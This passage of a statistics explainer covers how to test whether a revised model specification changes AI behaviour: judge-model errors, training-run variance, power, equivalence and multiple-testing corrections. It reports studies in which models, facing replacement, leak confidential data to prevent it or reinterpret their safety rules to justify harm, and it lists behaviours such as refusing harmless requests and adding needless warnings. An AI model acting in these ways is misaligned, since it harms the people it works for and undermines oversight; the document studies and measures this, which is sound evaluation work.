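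Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts on the other replies to make that rate more precise. It needs human labels for each model, but it remains stable when the judge is poor because it doesn't divide by $1-f-g$. For a test as small as the illustrative one, people could instead label all 1,000 replies, twice as many as the last row of the table requires.

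### A judge checked against people

Chang and colleagues used a judge model to score 150 models, then audited it. Two of the authors labelled 400 responses to harmful requests without knowing the judge's labels or which model had written each response. The judge had marked an estimated 55% of responses to harmful requests as failures to refuse, compared with 30% for the authors. It marked 98% of the responses that the authors considered failures, but also about 37% of the rest.

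To correct for this, the researchers multiplied the judge's failure rates by the share of its failure verdicts that people confirmed, roughly half. The mean failure rate across the 150 models, which they call vulnerability, fell from 0.528 to 0.278 (95% interval 0.230 to 0.324). This is a reasonable way to correct an average when a judge misses few failures, but it is less suitable for comparing models. It roughly halves every difference between models, whereas the true differences are larger than the observed ones if the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

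The judge's errors could also have inflated the finding that models fine-tuned from the same base fail on more similar sets of requests than models from separate pretraining runs. Models with the same base write nearly identical responses, so the judge might make the same mistake on both. To check this, the authors labelled another 1,200 responses by hand, three from each of four models to each of 100 requests. The difference between the two average correlations was 0.203 with the judge's verdicts and 0.156 with the human labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294). The difference therefore remained with human labels, but the sample was too small to rule out that the judge had inflated it considerably.

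The same labels give failure rates for the four models:

| Model | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Base 1, fine-tuning seed 1 | 49.3% | 26.7% |
| Base 1, fine-tuning seed 2 | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Base 2, fine-tuning seed 1 | 49.3% | 33.9% |
| Base 2, fine-tuning seed 2 | 47.0% | 31.4% |

The judge gave the first model a failure rate 4 points higher than the second's, while people gave it one about 2 points lower. The two models differ only in their fine-tuning seed, and the judge's false-positive rates for them work out at roughly 32% and 25%. With fewer than 300 scored responses per model, the difference in false-positive rates and both gaps in failure rates could be due to chance. The judge also gave identical failure rates to two models that people scored 7 points apart.

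The researchers tested whether the judge's precision depended on the pretraining text and found no sign that it did. But they had only about 16 labelled responses for each text, and they say this result is not evidence that the judge errs equally on all of them. Similarly, a developer who labels a few dozen replies from each variant and finds no difference in the judge's precision would not have evidence that it errs equally on all variants.

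### Judges that change their verdicts

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. The median was 4% to 6%, because a few questions produced most of the disagreement. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and ran the judges at a temperature of 1, so the average is probably higher than it would be for clearer cases. On ten of the questions, rewording the instruction without changing its meaning changed the most common verdict in 25% of cases.

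Some of that 25% could be ordinary inconsistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues separated this from the effect of rewording, using 880 items and 25 judges. Each judge scored each item under two wordings of the instruction and also repeated the original wording. Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did, by an extra 5.7 points when judges decided whether a statement was true, 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and 3 to 5 points when they chose between two texts. A yes-or-no verdict on flattery most resembles judging whether a statement is true, though it is more subjective.

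*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects. The researchers ran 825 combinations of dataset, judging task, model and wording, using 12 datasets, five models and five wordings of each instruction. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the models received the same instruction each time, but averaged about 0.40 across the different wordings. Some rewordings changed the role given to the judge or the description of the output, which may explain part of the drop. But ten people given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, so the changes can't have altered the task very much.

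Random variation in the judge's verdicts on individual replies shrinks the measured gap between A and B and adds noise. The usual standard error already includes that noise because it is calculated from those verdicts. But the wording of the judge's instruction applies to all 1,000 replies. A wording that makes the judge stricter on warm replies would change A's rate more than B's, and the standard error would not reflect this.

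A judge can also be consistent but inaccurate. One that marks every warm opening as flattery could give the same verdict every time, under any wording. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, therefore first check whether a judge's ratings are stable under typos, extra line breaks and synonyms in its instructions. They compare the judge's ratings with people's only if the judge passes this check.

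### Disagreement between judges

Messing measured how much safety scores depend on the choice of judge. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each classified 141 items, each a request and a model's response, as safe or unsafe. Messing varied the wording of the judges' instructions but not the requests or responses. Using five wordings, three temperatures and eight repetitions, the judges produced 50,760 verdicts.

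Disagreement between judges about particular items (the item-by-judge interaction) was the largest source of variance, at 43.9%. The wording and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges largely agreed on the overall share of safe responses and gave the same verdict on most items. They differed on the roughly 6% of cases that were borderline, where they had to decide whether a refusal was adequate.

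The small share for wording may not hold elsewhere, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and Messing expects them to be more alike than instructions written by different researchers. The shares also describe verdicts on one set of responses, not the gap between two models, and Messing's analysis doesn't include errors that depend on which model wrote the response.

Stronger judges didn't agree more with each other. On 24 of the items, the interaction between item and judge accounted for 23.8% of the variance with the original three judges and 60.6% with the stronger three (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

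### Human labels, several judges and a fixed judge

Blind human labels are the most direct way to find unequal errors. The developer mixes replies from both variants, hides which model wrote each one and what the judge decided, and has people label them. Comparing these labels with the judge's decisions gives the judge's error rates for A and B separately. This takes a lot of labels. With 200 frank replies from each model, the difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 1.25% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so even a difference large enough to explain the whole reported gap would be barely detectable.

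People also disagree about what counts as the behaviour. When Chang and colleagues labelled 1,200 responses, the two authors disagreed 152 times about whether a response was a refusal or harmless compliance, and in 145 of those cases the same author had chosen refusal. The developer has to define the line between the two in advance, because labelling can't settle it. Blinding is also imperfect if the variants differ in style, since people may learn to recognise model B by its missing pleasantries. People, too, may mistake warmth for flattery.

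Using several judges reduces the effect of each one's individual errors. In Messing's safety data, using one judge instead of three increased the variance of the score by 55%. But a panel can't remove an error that all its members make. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Agreement between judges is therefore only weak evidence that they are right. In an earlier audit by Chang and colleagues, two judges that agreed with each other were both wrong in roughly 6% to 9% of cases.

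Fixing the judge's version, instructions and settings prevents changes in the judge from affecting the comparison. If the developer tested model A in March and model B in June, and the judge's provider updated it in between, the measured difference between the models would include the effect of the update. A developer who saved the replies can easily correct this by scoring both sets again with the same judge. However, a fixed judge can still have different error rates on A's replies and B's because the replies differ in style, and the developer can detect this only with labels for both variants.

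## How many training runs and questions a small difference requires

Suppose the developer has checked the judge against people, tried several wordings, and still finds that model A flatters users about 3 percentage points more often than model B. The developer can find out whether the revised specification caused that gap only by doing more training runs. A run usually costs far more than another batch of questions, so the developer needs to know how many runs are necessary.

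### A training run is one observation

Model A answered 500 questions, but specification A has produced only one model, and the same chance variation in that model's training affects all 500 answers. Each question counts as an observation when comparing models A and B, but only each training run does when comparing the specifications. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) applies the same rule to checkpoints, treating them as repeated measurements of one run, so ten checkpoints of model A would not count as ten models.

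A developer who treats answers, rather than training runs, as the sample will make more false claims about specifications as the number of questions grows. Suppose specifications A and B produce equal flattery on average, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 2.1 points, a figure borrowed from Chang and colleagues' refusal study. With 500 questions, the paired standard error is 1.84 points, so any gap above 3.6 points looks significant. Two independent runs, one from each specification, would differ by more than that about 30% of the time. With 50,000 questions, the threshold falls to 0.36 points, and about 90% of pairs would exceed it.

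An improvement seen with one seed can disappear when more seeds are run. In a competition entry described in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the error score with seed 42 fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 examples, which suggested that more data helped. The team then trained models with three new seeds at each of four training set sizes, and the average error stayed between 0.0397 and 0.0407.

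A repeat run should start from the first random step after the specification is written. In many recipes, a language model writes the training conversations from the specification, and a second set would differ from the first by chance. If the developer trains four seeds on one set, the results don't reflect that variation, so they are better evidence about those conversations than about the specification.

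### What each kind of spending reduces

Suppose the developer trains $R$ models on each specification, tests them all on the same $n$ questions, and samples $K$ answers to each question from each model. The squared standard error of the difference between the two specifications is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{a}{nRK}$$

Here $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the specifications' average flattery rates, and $a$ is the answer noise of one A model plus one B model. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs of game-playing agent over 30 training seeds each, uses a similar statistical model with an extra term for seeds that do unusually well or badly on particular test maps. The formula above omits this term, which would shrink with more runs and with more questions.

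For the illustrative pair, $\sigma_q^2$ is 0.029 and $a$ is 0.14. The next table gives each term in squared percentage points.

| Runs per specification | Questions | Answers per question | Run term | Question term | Answer term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 8.82 | 0.58 | 2.80 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 8.82 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 8.82 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 3.0 |
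| 10 | 500 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 1.3 |

The first row is the developer's original test. Without the run term, its standard error would be 1.84 points, as in the paired comparison. The other three rows use 5,000 answers per specification, ten times as many, but only the last row spreads them over ten models. Adding runs reduces both the run term and the answer term, because each new model provides new answers. It doesn't reduce the question term, which makes up a third of the variance in the last row, so at that point more questions become worth adding.

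We can also work out how many answers to collect from each model on a fixed budget. If a training run costs as much as $c$ answers, and we ignore the question term, the best number of answers per model is

$$m = \sqrt{c \times \frac{a/2}{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}}$$

In the example, the fraction is about 159. If a run costs as much as 10,000 answers, the developer should take about 1,260 answers from each model and spend the rest of the budget on more training runs. Even if a run costs as much as a million answers, the best number is only about 12,600 answers per model.

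### Power and the minimum detectable difference

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size that exists. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. With a significance level of 5% and normally distributed errors, it is

$$\text{MDD} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \mathrm{SE}$$

An estimate is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all estimates would fall short of that threshold. If the true difference were 0.84 standard errors larger, only 20% would.

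A "run" can mean a training run or a repeated test of a finished model. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which uses the second sense, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs per agent if the runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Similarly, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an example of Miller's in which more answers per question lowered the minimum detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Miller's formula has no term for training, so it gives the minimum detectable difference between two models, and the minimum for their specifications is larger.

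For the illustrative pair, the minimum detectable differences in percentage points are:

| Runs per specification | Run noise only, normal approximation | Run noise only, corrected for few runs | All three terms, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | no estimate possible | 9.8 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

The normal approximation assumes that the run-to-run standard deviation is known. A developer who estimates it from the same few runs will sometimes get a value that is much too small, and Student's t distribution corrects for this by raising the threshold. With four runs per specification, the estimated difference has to be 2.45 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and with two runs, 4.30. This correction doubles the minimum detectable difference at two runs but barely changes it at ten.

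If run noise were the only noise, detecting a true 3-point difference would take eight runs per specification under the normal approximation, or nine with the correction. Testing noise raises that number. With one answer to each question, the normal approximation gives 21 runs per specification for 500 questions and ten for 2,000, so a developer who can do several runs should also write more questions.

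Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this calculation for their Greek reasoning models, where three seeds gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They rearranged the formula to give the number of runs for each recipe:

$$R \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.28 corresponds to 90% power. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points about 40. At 80% power, the same formula gives 8 and 30. They didn't have the resources to run either number of seeds, and they describe that as the finding.

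### The spread between runs is hard to estimate

These figures depend on the square of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$. Detecting Kirouane and Petrocheilos's 6.3-point effect would take 3 seeds per recipe if $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ were 2.3 points, the low end of their 95% interval, and about 400 if it were 27.7 points, the high end.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, estimated the spread from six runs. One entry in its table of required seeds is 94, which the paper describes as "more than anyone will train". The number required also changed with the training recipe. For one measure of fairness, it fell from five seeds to one when the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours of speech.

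With only two runs, the estimate of run-to-run variation is even less reliable. The 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) estimates a minimum detectable difference of about 0.03 after adding the variance between two control seeds, and bases no claim on a smaller difference. This is more careful than most papers, but the true threshold could be well above 0.03.

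Pooling is a cheaper way to get a usable estimate. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested 16 configurations of a small language model. Two seeds tell us little about the spread for any one configuration, but the researchers combined the differences from 15 configurations with five runs of the sixteenth. If each of $m$ recipes has two runs that differ by $\delta_i$, the pooled estimate is

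$$\hat\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i^2$$

An earlier estimate, made before the repeated runs, inferred the noise from the spread of the effects, on the assumption that most of them were zero. It gave a standard error of 0.0102 for an effect measured with one seed. The repeated runs imply about 0.0018.

A developer who revises a specification several times a year could build up a pooled estimate of the spread between runs by training every version twice. With that estimate, the developer could also compare specifications using one run each, though only for differences of 8 points or more in the illustrative case. Pooling assumes that every recipe has the same spread. That assumption is worth checking, because one form of training example gave far more variable results than three others in Han's Korean models.

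### Tests for a handful of runs

Suppose the developer trains three more models on each specification with new seeds and runs the flattery test on all of them. These rates are also illustrative.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification A | 20.0% | 22.4% | 18.2% | 23.0% | 20.9% |
| Specification B | 17.0% | 15.6% | 18.6% | 19.2% | 17.6% |

The t-test compares the difference between the averages with the spread within each row. With $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ as the variances of the two rows,

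$$t = \frac{20.9 - 17.6}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/4}} = \frac{3.3}{\sqrt{(4.92 + 2.64)/4}} = 2.40$$

With four runs in each row, $t$ has to reach 2.45 for significance at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.053, and the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.7 points. A developer who used the normal distribution instead, with its threshold of 1.96, would have got a p-value of 0.016 and reported an improvement.

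This test uses only the eight rates, not the 4,000 answers behind them. It loses little because the spread among the rates already includes answer noise, as with the eight wordings. The spread does not include question noise, so the result holds only for these 500 questions. Adding the question term of 0.58 to the variance would raise the standard error from 1.37 to 1.57 points.

A permutation test does not assume that rates are normally distributed. If the specification made no difference, the labels A and B would be arbitrary, and every split of the eight models into two groups of four would be equally likely. In the example, six of the 70 possible splits give a difference of at least 3.3 points in either direction, so the p-value is 6/70, or 0.086.

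The number of runs limits how small the permutation test's p-value can be. With three runs per specification, there are only 20 ways to split the six models, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The result can't be significant at the 0.05 level, however large the effect. With four runs per specification, the smallest value is 2/70, or 0.029, which requires every model on one side to score below every model on the other. If the runs are paired by seed, the test swaps labels only within each pair, and it takes at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

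After measuring the noise, Kirouane and Petrocheilos still believed only one accuracy effect, a 6.9-point effect from adding a second training phase. They estimated it across 15 separately trained models, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0008. The effect is smaller than the 7.7-point range they had seen between seeds, so a single pair of runs could not have established it, but an average over many runs could.

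The third method, Sellam and colleagues' multi-bootstrap, allows for runs and questions together. The procedure is:

1. Draw $R$ runs at random from the $R$ available for each specification, allowing repeats.
2. Draw $n$ questions at random from the $n$ available, allowing repeats, and use the same questions for both specifications.
3. Calculate the difference between the specifications from these runs and questions.
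4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

If each A model shares a starting checkpoint with a B model, step 1 draws each pair as a unit, which keeps the benefit of pairing. Otherwise, it draws the two sets of runs separately. The share of results below zero is a one-sided p-value for the claim that the difference is positive.

Sellam and colleagues used the method to check whether training BERT on sentences with swapped pronouns from the start lowers a measure of gender bias more than adding those sentences at the end. They tested 25 runs of each version on 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. A researcher who considered only the variation between runs would have reported a clear improvement.

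The mathematical guarantee behind the multi-bootstrap requires many runs as well as many questions. With four runs per specification, resampling gives a run-level standard error that is about 13% too small on average, and the method doesn't compensate by using the wider t threshold. With one run per specification, step 1 draws the same model every time, so the error bar looks ordinary but leaves out run-to-run variation entirely. For three to five runs, a t-test with the question term added to its standard error is safer.

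None of these methods works well when a rare run gives an extreme result. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a model on arithmetic with random rewards and repeated the training 16 times. The average gain was 4.5 points, but one run rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Four runs picked at random from those 16 would have a 75% chance of missing the extreme one, and would then show a small average gain and a small spread. Random rewards are an unusual way to train a model, but one of the three Greek models also scored far below the other two, so it is worth looking at the individual rates before relying on their average.

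### Three specifications, four seeds

In the study of model spec midtraining that produced the two cheese-loving models, Li and colleagues also compared more realistic specifications. Some developers write mostly rules, while others explain the reasons for them, and the researchers tested which approach leads to better behaviour in new situations. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The Rules Spec only states the rules. The Value-Augmented Spec also explains the reasoning behind each rule. The Rule-Augmented Spec instead expands each rule into many subrules, and is about as long as the Value-Augmented Spec.

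For each specification, they trained Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B on documents discussing it and then on conversations that follow it, using the same amount of data each time. In the test, the model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Both longer specifications led to fewer harmful actions than the Rules Spec.

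The study trained four seeds for each specification, which makes it one of the few comparisons of specifications with any replication. The announcement charts the overall rates with error bars that extend one standard error on each side of the average. With four runs, such a bar contains the true average only about 61% of the time, and a 95% interval is more than three times as wide. Bars that don't overlap, which readers often take as proof of a difference, can therefore appear when the difference isn't statistically significant. If two bars of equal length just fail to touch, the p-value is about 0.21. For significance at the 5% level, the averages have to be about 3.5 standard errors apart, which leaves a gap of about 1.5 standard errors between the bars.

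The announcement gives numbers for what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, a form of bad reasoning in which the model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. It also gives numbers comparing their full method with an existing one, fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning but without the documents. For each contrast, the next table gives the largest run-to-run standard deviation at which a t-test with four runs on each side would still be significant, assuming that the policy misuse rates, like the others, are averages over four runs.

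| Contrast | Model | Rates | Largest standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions: full method and existing method | Qwen2.5 | 5% and 48% | 25 |
| Harmful actions: full method and existing method | Qwen3 | 7% and 14% | 4.0 |
| Policy misuse: values and rules only | Qwen2.5 | 2% and 20% | 10.4 |
| Policy misuse: values and subrules | Qwen2.5 | 2% and 12% | 5.8 |
| Policy misuse: subrules and rules only | Qwen2.5 | 12% and 20% | 4.6 |
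| Policy misuse: values and rules only | Qwen3 | 0% and 6% | 3.5 |
| Policy misuse: values and subrules | Qwen3 | 0% and 2% | 1.2 |

The 43-point contrast in the first row is secure, because runs would have to vary by 25 points to undermine it, several times the spread in most of the fine-tuning studies. The 18-point effect of explaining values to Qwen2.5 is probably secure too. Whether the other contrasts are significant depends on the spread between runs, which the announcement doesn't report. If the spread were 2.1 points, as in the refusal study, all of them except the last would be significant. If it were 4.4 points, as in the Greek models, only the 10-point and 8-point contrasts would be. Rates close to zero usually vary less between runs, so the evidence for the Qwen3 contrasts may be stronger than this comparison suggests.

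The contrast between values and subrules matters most for how to write a specification, because the two documents are the same length. The evidence favours explaining values, but not decisively. The three specifications rank in the same order in both models, but that would happen one time in six even if the specifications made no difference. Publishing the eight individual rates behind each contrast would settle the matter, at least for these specifications. If all four values models misused their rules less often than all four subrules models, the permutation test would give a p-value of 0.029.

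Another chart in the same announcement shows that models trained on the documents behaved better at every amount of fine-tuning data, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Its error bands look like the others, but they show variation among tests for a single training seed. The consistency across amounts is some evidence that the difference is real, since each amount needs its own fine-tuning run. If those runs all started from one midtrained model, though, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs.

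Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reproduced the basic effect and then found conditions that removed it. They trained models to assign ships to trade routes, using documents that described either a charter of fair rules or the pursuit of profit. They then fine-tuned the models on examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit, it followed the charter 13% of the time. This 77-point drop is too large to plausibly be run-to-run variation, even with one run per condition.

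A smaller result in the same study is less certain. Two of the charter's rules appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning. The documents raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. If each rate comes from one run, a difference must exceed about 6 points to be significant when the run-to-run standard deviation is 2.1 points, or about 12 points when it is 4.4. The 34-point rise exceeds both thresholds, but the 11-point rise exceeds only the first. The 2% result also shows that even when many seeds establish that one specification works better than another within a recipe, a slight change to the rest of the recipe may reverse that ranking.

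### Showing that a revision changed nothing

A developer who rewrites the passage on flattery may also want to show that refusals stayed the same. A p-value above 0.05 in a test for a difference doesn't show this, though developers usually report it as no change, because a weak test rarely detects a small difference. With one run per specification, the test would miss a true difference of 3 points in the illustrative case about 86% of the time.

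An equivalence test assumes that the variants differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The developer first declares a margin $m$, below which a difference is too small to matter. The two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the true difference is at least $m$ and that it is at most $-m$. If it rejects both at the 5% level, the developer can claim equivalence within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$.

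For the original flattery result, the 90% interval for the effect of the specification runs from −2.7 to 8.7 points. It contains zero and extends far past a margin of 2 points, so the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence. The developer would need a standard error of about 0.68 points to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points when the true difference is zero. That takes 19 runs per specification with unlimited questions, or 30 with 2,000 questions, compared with eight or ten to detect a 3-point difference.

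The equivalence margin has to be set independently of the data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets it at 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. A wide margin makes equivalence easy to show but nearly meaningless. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an equivalence test on three run averages that succeeds with a margin of 5 points, but elsewhere it treats a 5-point effect as meaningful. The paper notes that equivalence within that margin is compatible with an effect at the 5-point threshold.

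Equivalence claims without a margin are common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had declared a margin in advance. Similarly, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about aligned AI did not give alignment scores "substantially different" from training on documents about misaligned AI. The result is a useful warning against expecting too much from such documents, but a test can't support the claim until "substantially" is defined as a number.

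Singh gives tables of how many questions it takes to show that two finished models are equivalent. In a typical comparison from a collection of 1,707, the two models' results differ on 12% of questions, and the tables give 1,855 questions for a margin of 2 points. This figure is too low because the formula's multiplier of 2.49 standard errors allows for the estimate missing the margin on only one side. It can miss on either side, so when the true difference is zero, the power is about 60%, not the stated 80%. The correct multiplier is 2.93, which raises the figure to about 2,570 questions. Both figures leave out run-to-run variation, so they apply to two models and not to two specifications.

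Two models can also have equal rates but give many different answers. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. If model B flattered as many users as model A, some users could still get frank answers from B where A had flattered them, and others the reverse. A developer who claims that a revision changed nothing should say whether this means the overall rate or the individual replies.

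### Why significant results from weak designs are too large

Low power makes studies miss real differences, and it also makes their significant results less reliable. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe how significant results from small, noisy studies can get the direction of an effect wrong or exaggerate its size. They measure the exaggeration by the ratio of the estimate to the true effect.

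The significance threshold causes this exaggeration. With one run per specification and a standard error of 3.5 points, the developer's estimate has to be above 6.8 points to be significant. If specification B really reduces flattery by 3 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is more than twice the true value. The next table shows illustrative results for a true 3-point difference with 500 questions, calculated using the normal approximation.

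| Runs per specification | Power | Average size of a significant estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 8.6 points |
| 4 | 36% | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 62% | 3.8 points |

The direction is rarely wrong in these cases. But if the true difference is 1 point, a design with one run per specification has only 6% power. About one in five of its significant results would favour the wrong specification, and its significant estimates would average about eight times the true difference in magnitude.

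These calculations need a guess at the true effect, which Gelman and Carlin call the largest challenge of the method. The guess has to come from other evidence, because the study's own estimate is the number in doubt. They still recommend doing the calculation after a study as well as before it. Lakens disputes this in a 2025 blog post, *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*. He was surprised that Gelman, after recommending the calculations so forcefully in the article, had since written that they mainly have rhetorical value and were not a method to use in practice. For comparing specifications, the calculation is most useful before training, when even a rough guess is enough to show that one run per specification can produce either no finding or an inflated one.

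The inflation can also cause a replication to fail. Suppose one developer publishes a significant reduction of 8.6 points from a single pair of runs, and a second developer plans a follow-up large enough to detect an effect of that size. By the normal approximation, two runs per specification and 500 questions are enough. If the true reduction is 3 points, the follow-up has only about 22% power, so it will probably find nothing significant, and the second developer may wrongly conclude that the revised specification has no effect.

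## Testing many behaviours at once

A revised specification can change behaviours its author wasn't thinking about, so a careful developer tests model B on refusals, honesty and political balance as well as flattery. Each extra test makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

### How false findings accumulate

When two specifications produce the same behaviour, a test at the 5% level still reports a difference 5% of the time. If a developer runs $m$ independent tests and no true difference exists in any of them, the chance of at least one false finding is

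$$1 - 0.95^m$$

If a developer runs $m$ independent tests at the 5% significance level and the variants don't differ on any of the behaviours, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^m$. This is 64% for 20 tests and 97% for 66. The expected number of false findings is $0.05m$. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) introduces the problem with the example of 60 tests, where the expected number is three. If a developer tests 20 behaviours and publishes only the significant one, readers can't tell whether it is a fluke.

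Statisticians control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all the findings declared:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false findings}}{\text{all findings}}\right]$$

The false discovery rate is the fraction of findings that are false, averaged over imagined repetitions of the study. The fraction counts as zero when there are no findings. Controlling the rate at 5% allows a few false findings if there are many true ones. Because the rate is an average, a particular list of 20 findings could contain no false ones or four. If no behaviour truly differs, every finding is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false finding.

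### Ten p-values

Suppose the developer tests the eight models from the previous section, four for each specification, on nine more behaviours. The p-value of 0.053 for flattery comes from the earlier t-test on these invented models, and the other p-values are illustrative.

| Rank | Behaviour | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees with a user's false claim | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
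| 2 | Adds unnecessary warnings | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Refuses harmless requests | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Admits uncertainty | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Apologises repeatedly | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Helps with harmful requests | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Flatters the user | 0.053 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | Gives political opinions | 0.21 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | Invents sources | 0.48 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
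| 10 | Reveals confidential data | 0.77 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, six behaviours are significant. Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate, however the tests are correlated. It goes through the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $i$-th with $0.05/(m-i+1)$, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Here 0.001 and 0.004 pass and 0.012 fails, so the developer can declare two differences.

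Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation. It compares the p-value at rank $i$ with a threshold of $0.05\,i/m$, finds the lowest row in the table where the p-value is at or below its threshold, and declares a difference for that behaviour and every one above it. Here that is the fifth row, because 0.024 is below 0.025, so the developer can declare five differences. They include the fourth behaviour, even though its p-value of 0.021 is above its own threshold.

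The two procedures also give different results on real data. *ProactBench* (2026) calculates six correlations between one of its scores and existing benchmarks, across 16 models. Three are significant before correction and after Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, but none is significant after Holm's.

Software often prints adjusted p-values, which can be compared directly with 0.05. Holm's adjustment multiplies the $i$th smallest p-value by $m-i+1$, then raises any result that is lower than the previous one to equal it. This is why the fourth and fifth behaviours in the table both get 0.147. In *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, three pairs of models share an adjusted value of 0.065 for the same reason. The adjusted values help decide which behaviours pass, but they don't measure the evidence for each behaviour separately.

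The correction has to cover every test the developer ran, including those left out of the report. The *evalci* example ranks nine models and highlights the eight pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, but corrects for all 36 possible pairs. Similarly, a developer who compares three specifications with each other on ten behaviours has to correct for 30 tests, because there are three pairs for each behaviour.

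Confidence intervals need widening too. For samples smaller than 100, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction, which sets the confidence level of each interval at $0.95^{1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of behaviours tested. With ten behaviours, the level is 99.5%, and the interval for flattery widens from [−0.1, 6.7] to [−2.6, 9.2] points.

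Stricter thresholds require more training runs. A permutation test with four runs per specification can't give a p-value below 0.029, so no behaviour could pass Holm's first threshold of 0.005. With six runs per specification, the minimum is 0.002. Under the earlier assumptions, with run-to-run noise only, detecting a 3-point difference at the 0.005 level takes 14 runs per specification instead of eight.

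### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

Holm's procedure suits a short list of claims that a developer intends to publish, because readers will take each one as established. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure suits a broad screening of behaviours that the developer will test again. If two of 40 findings are false, the developer wastes only two follow-up tests.

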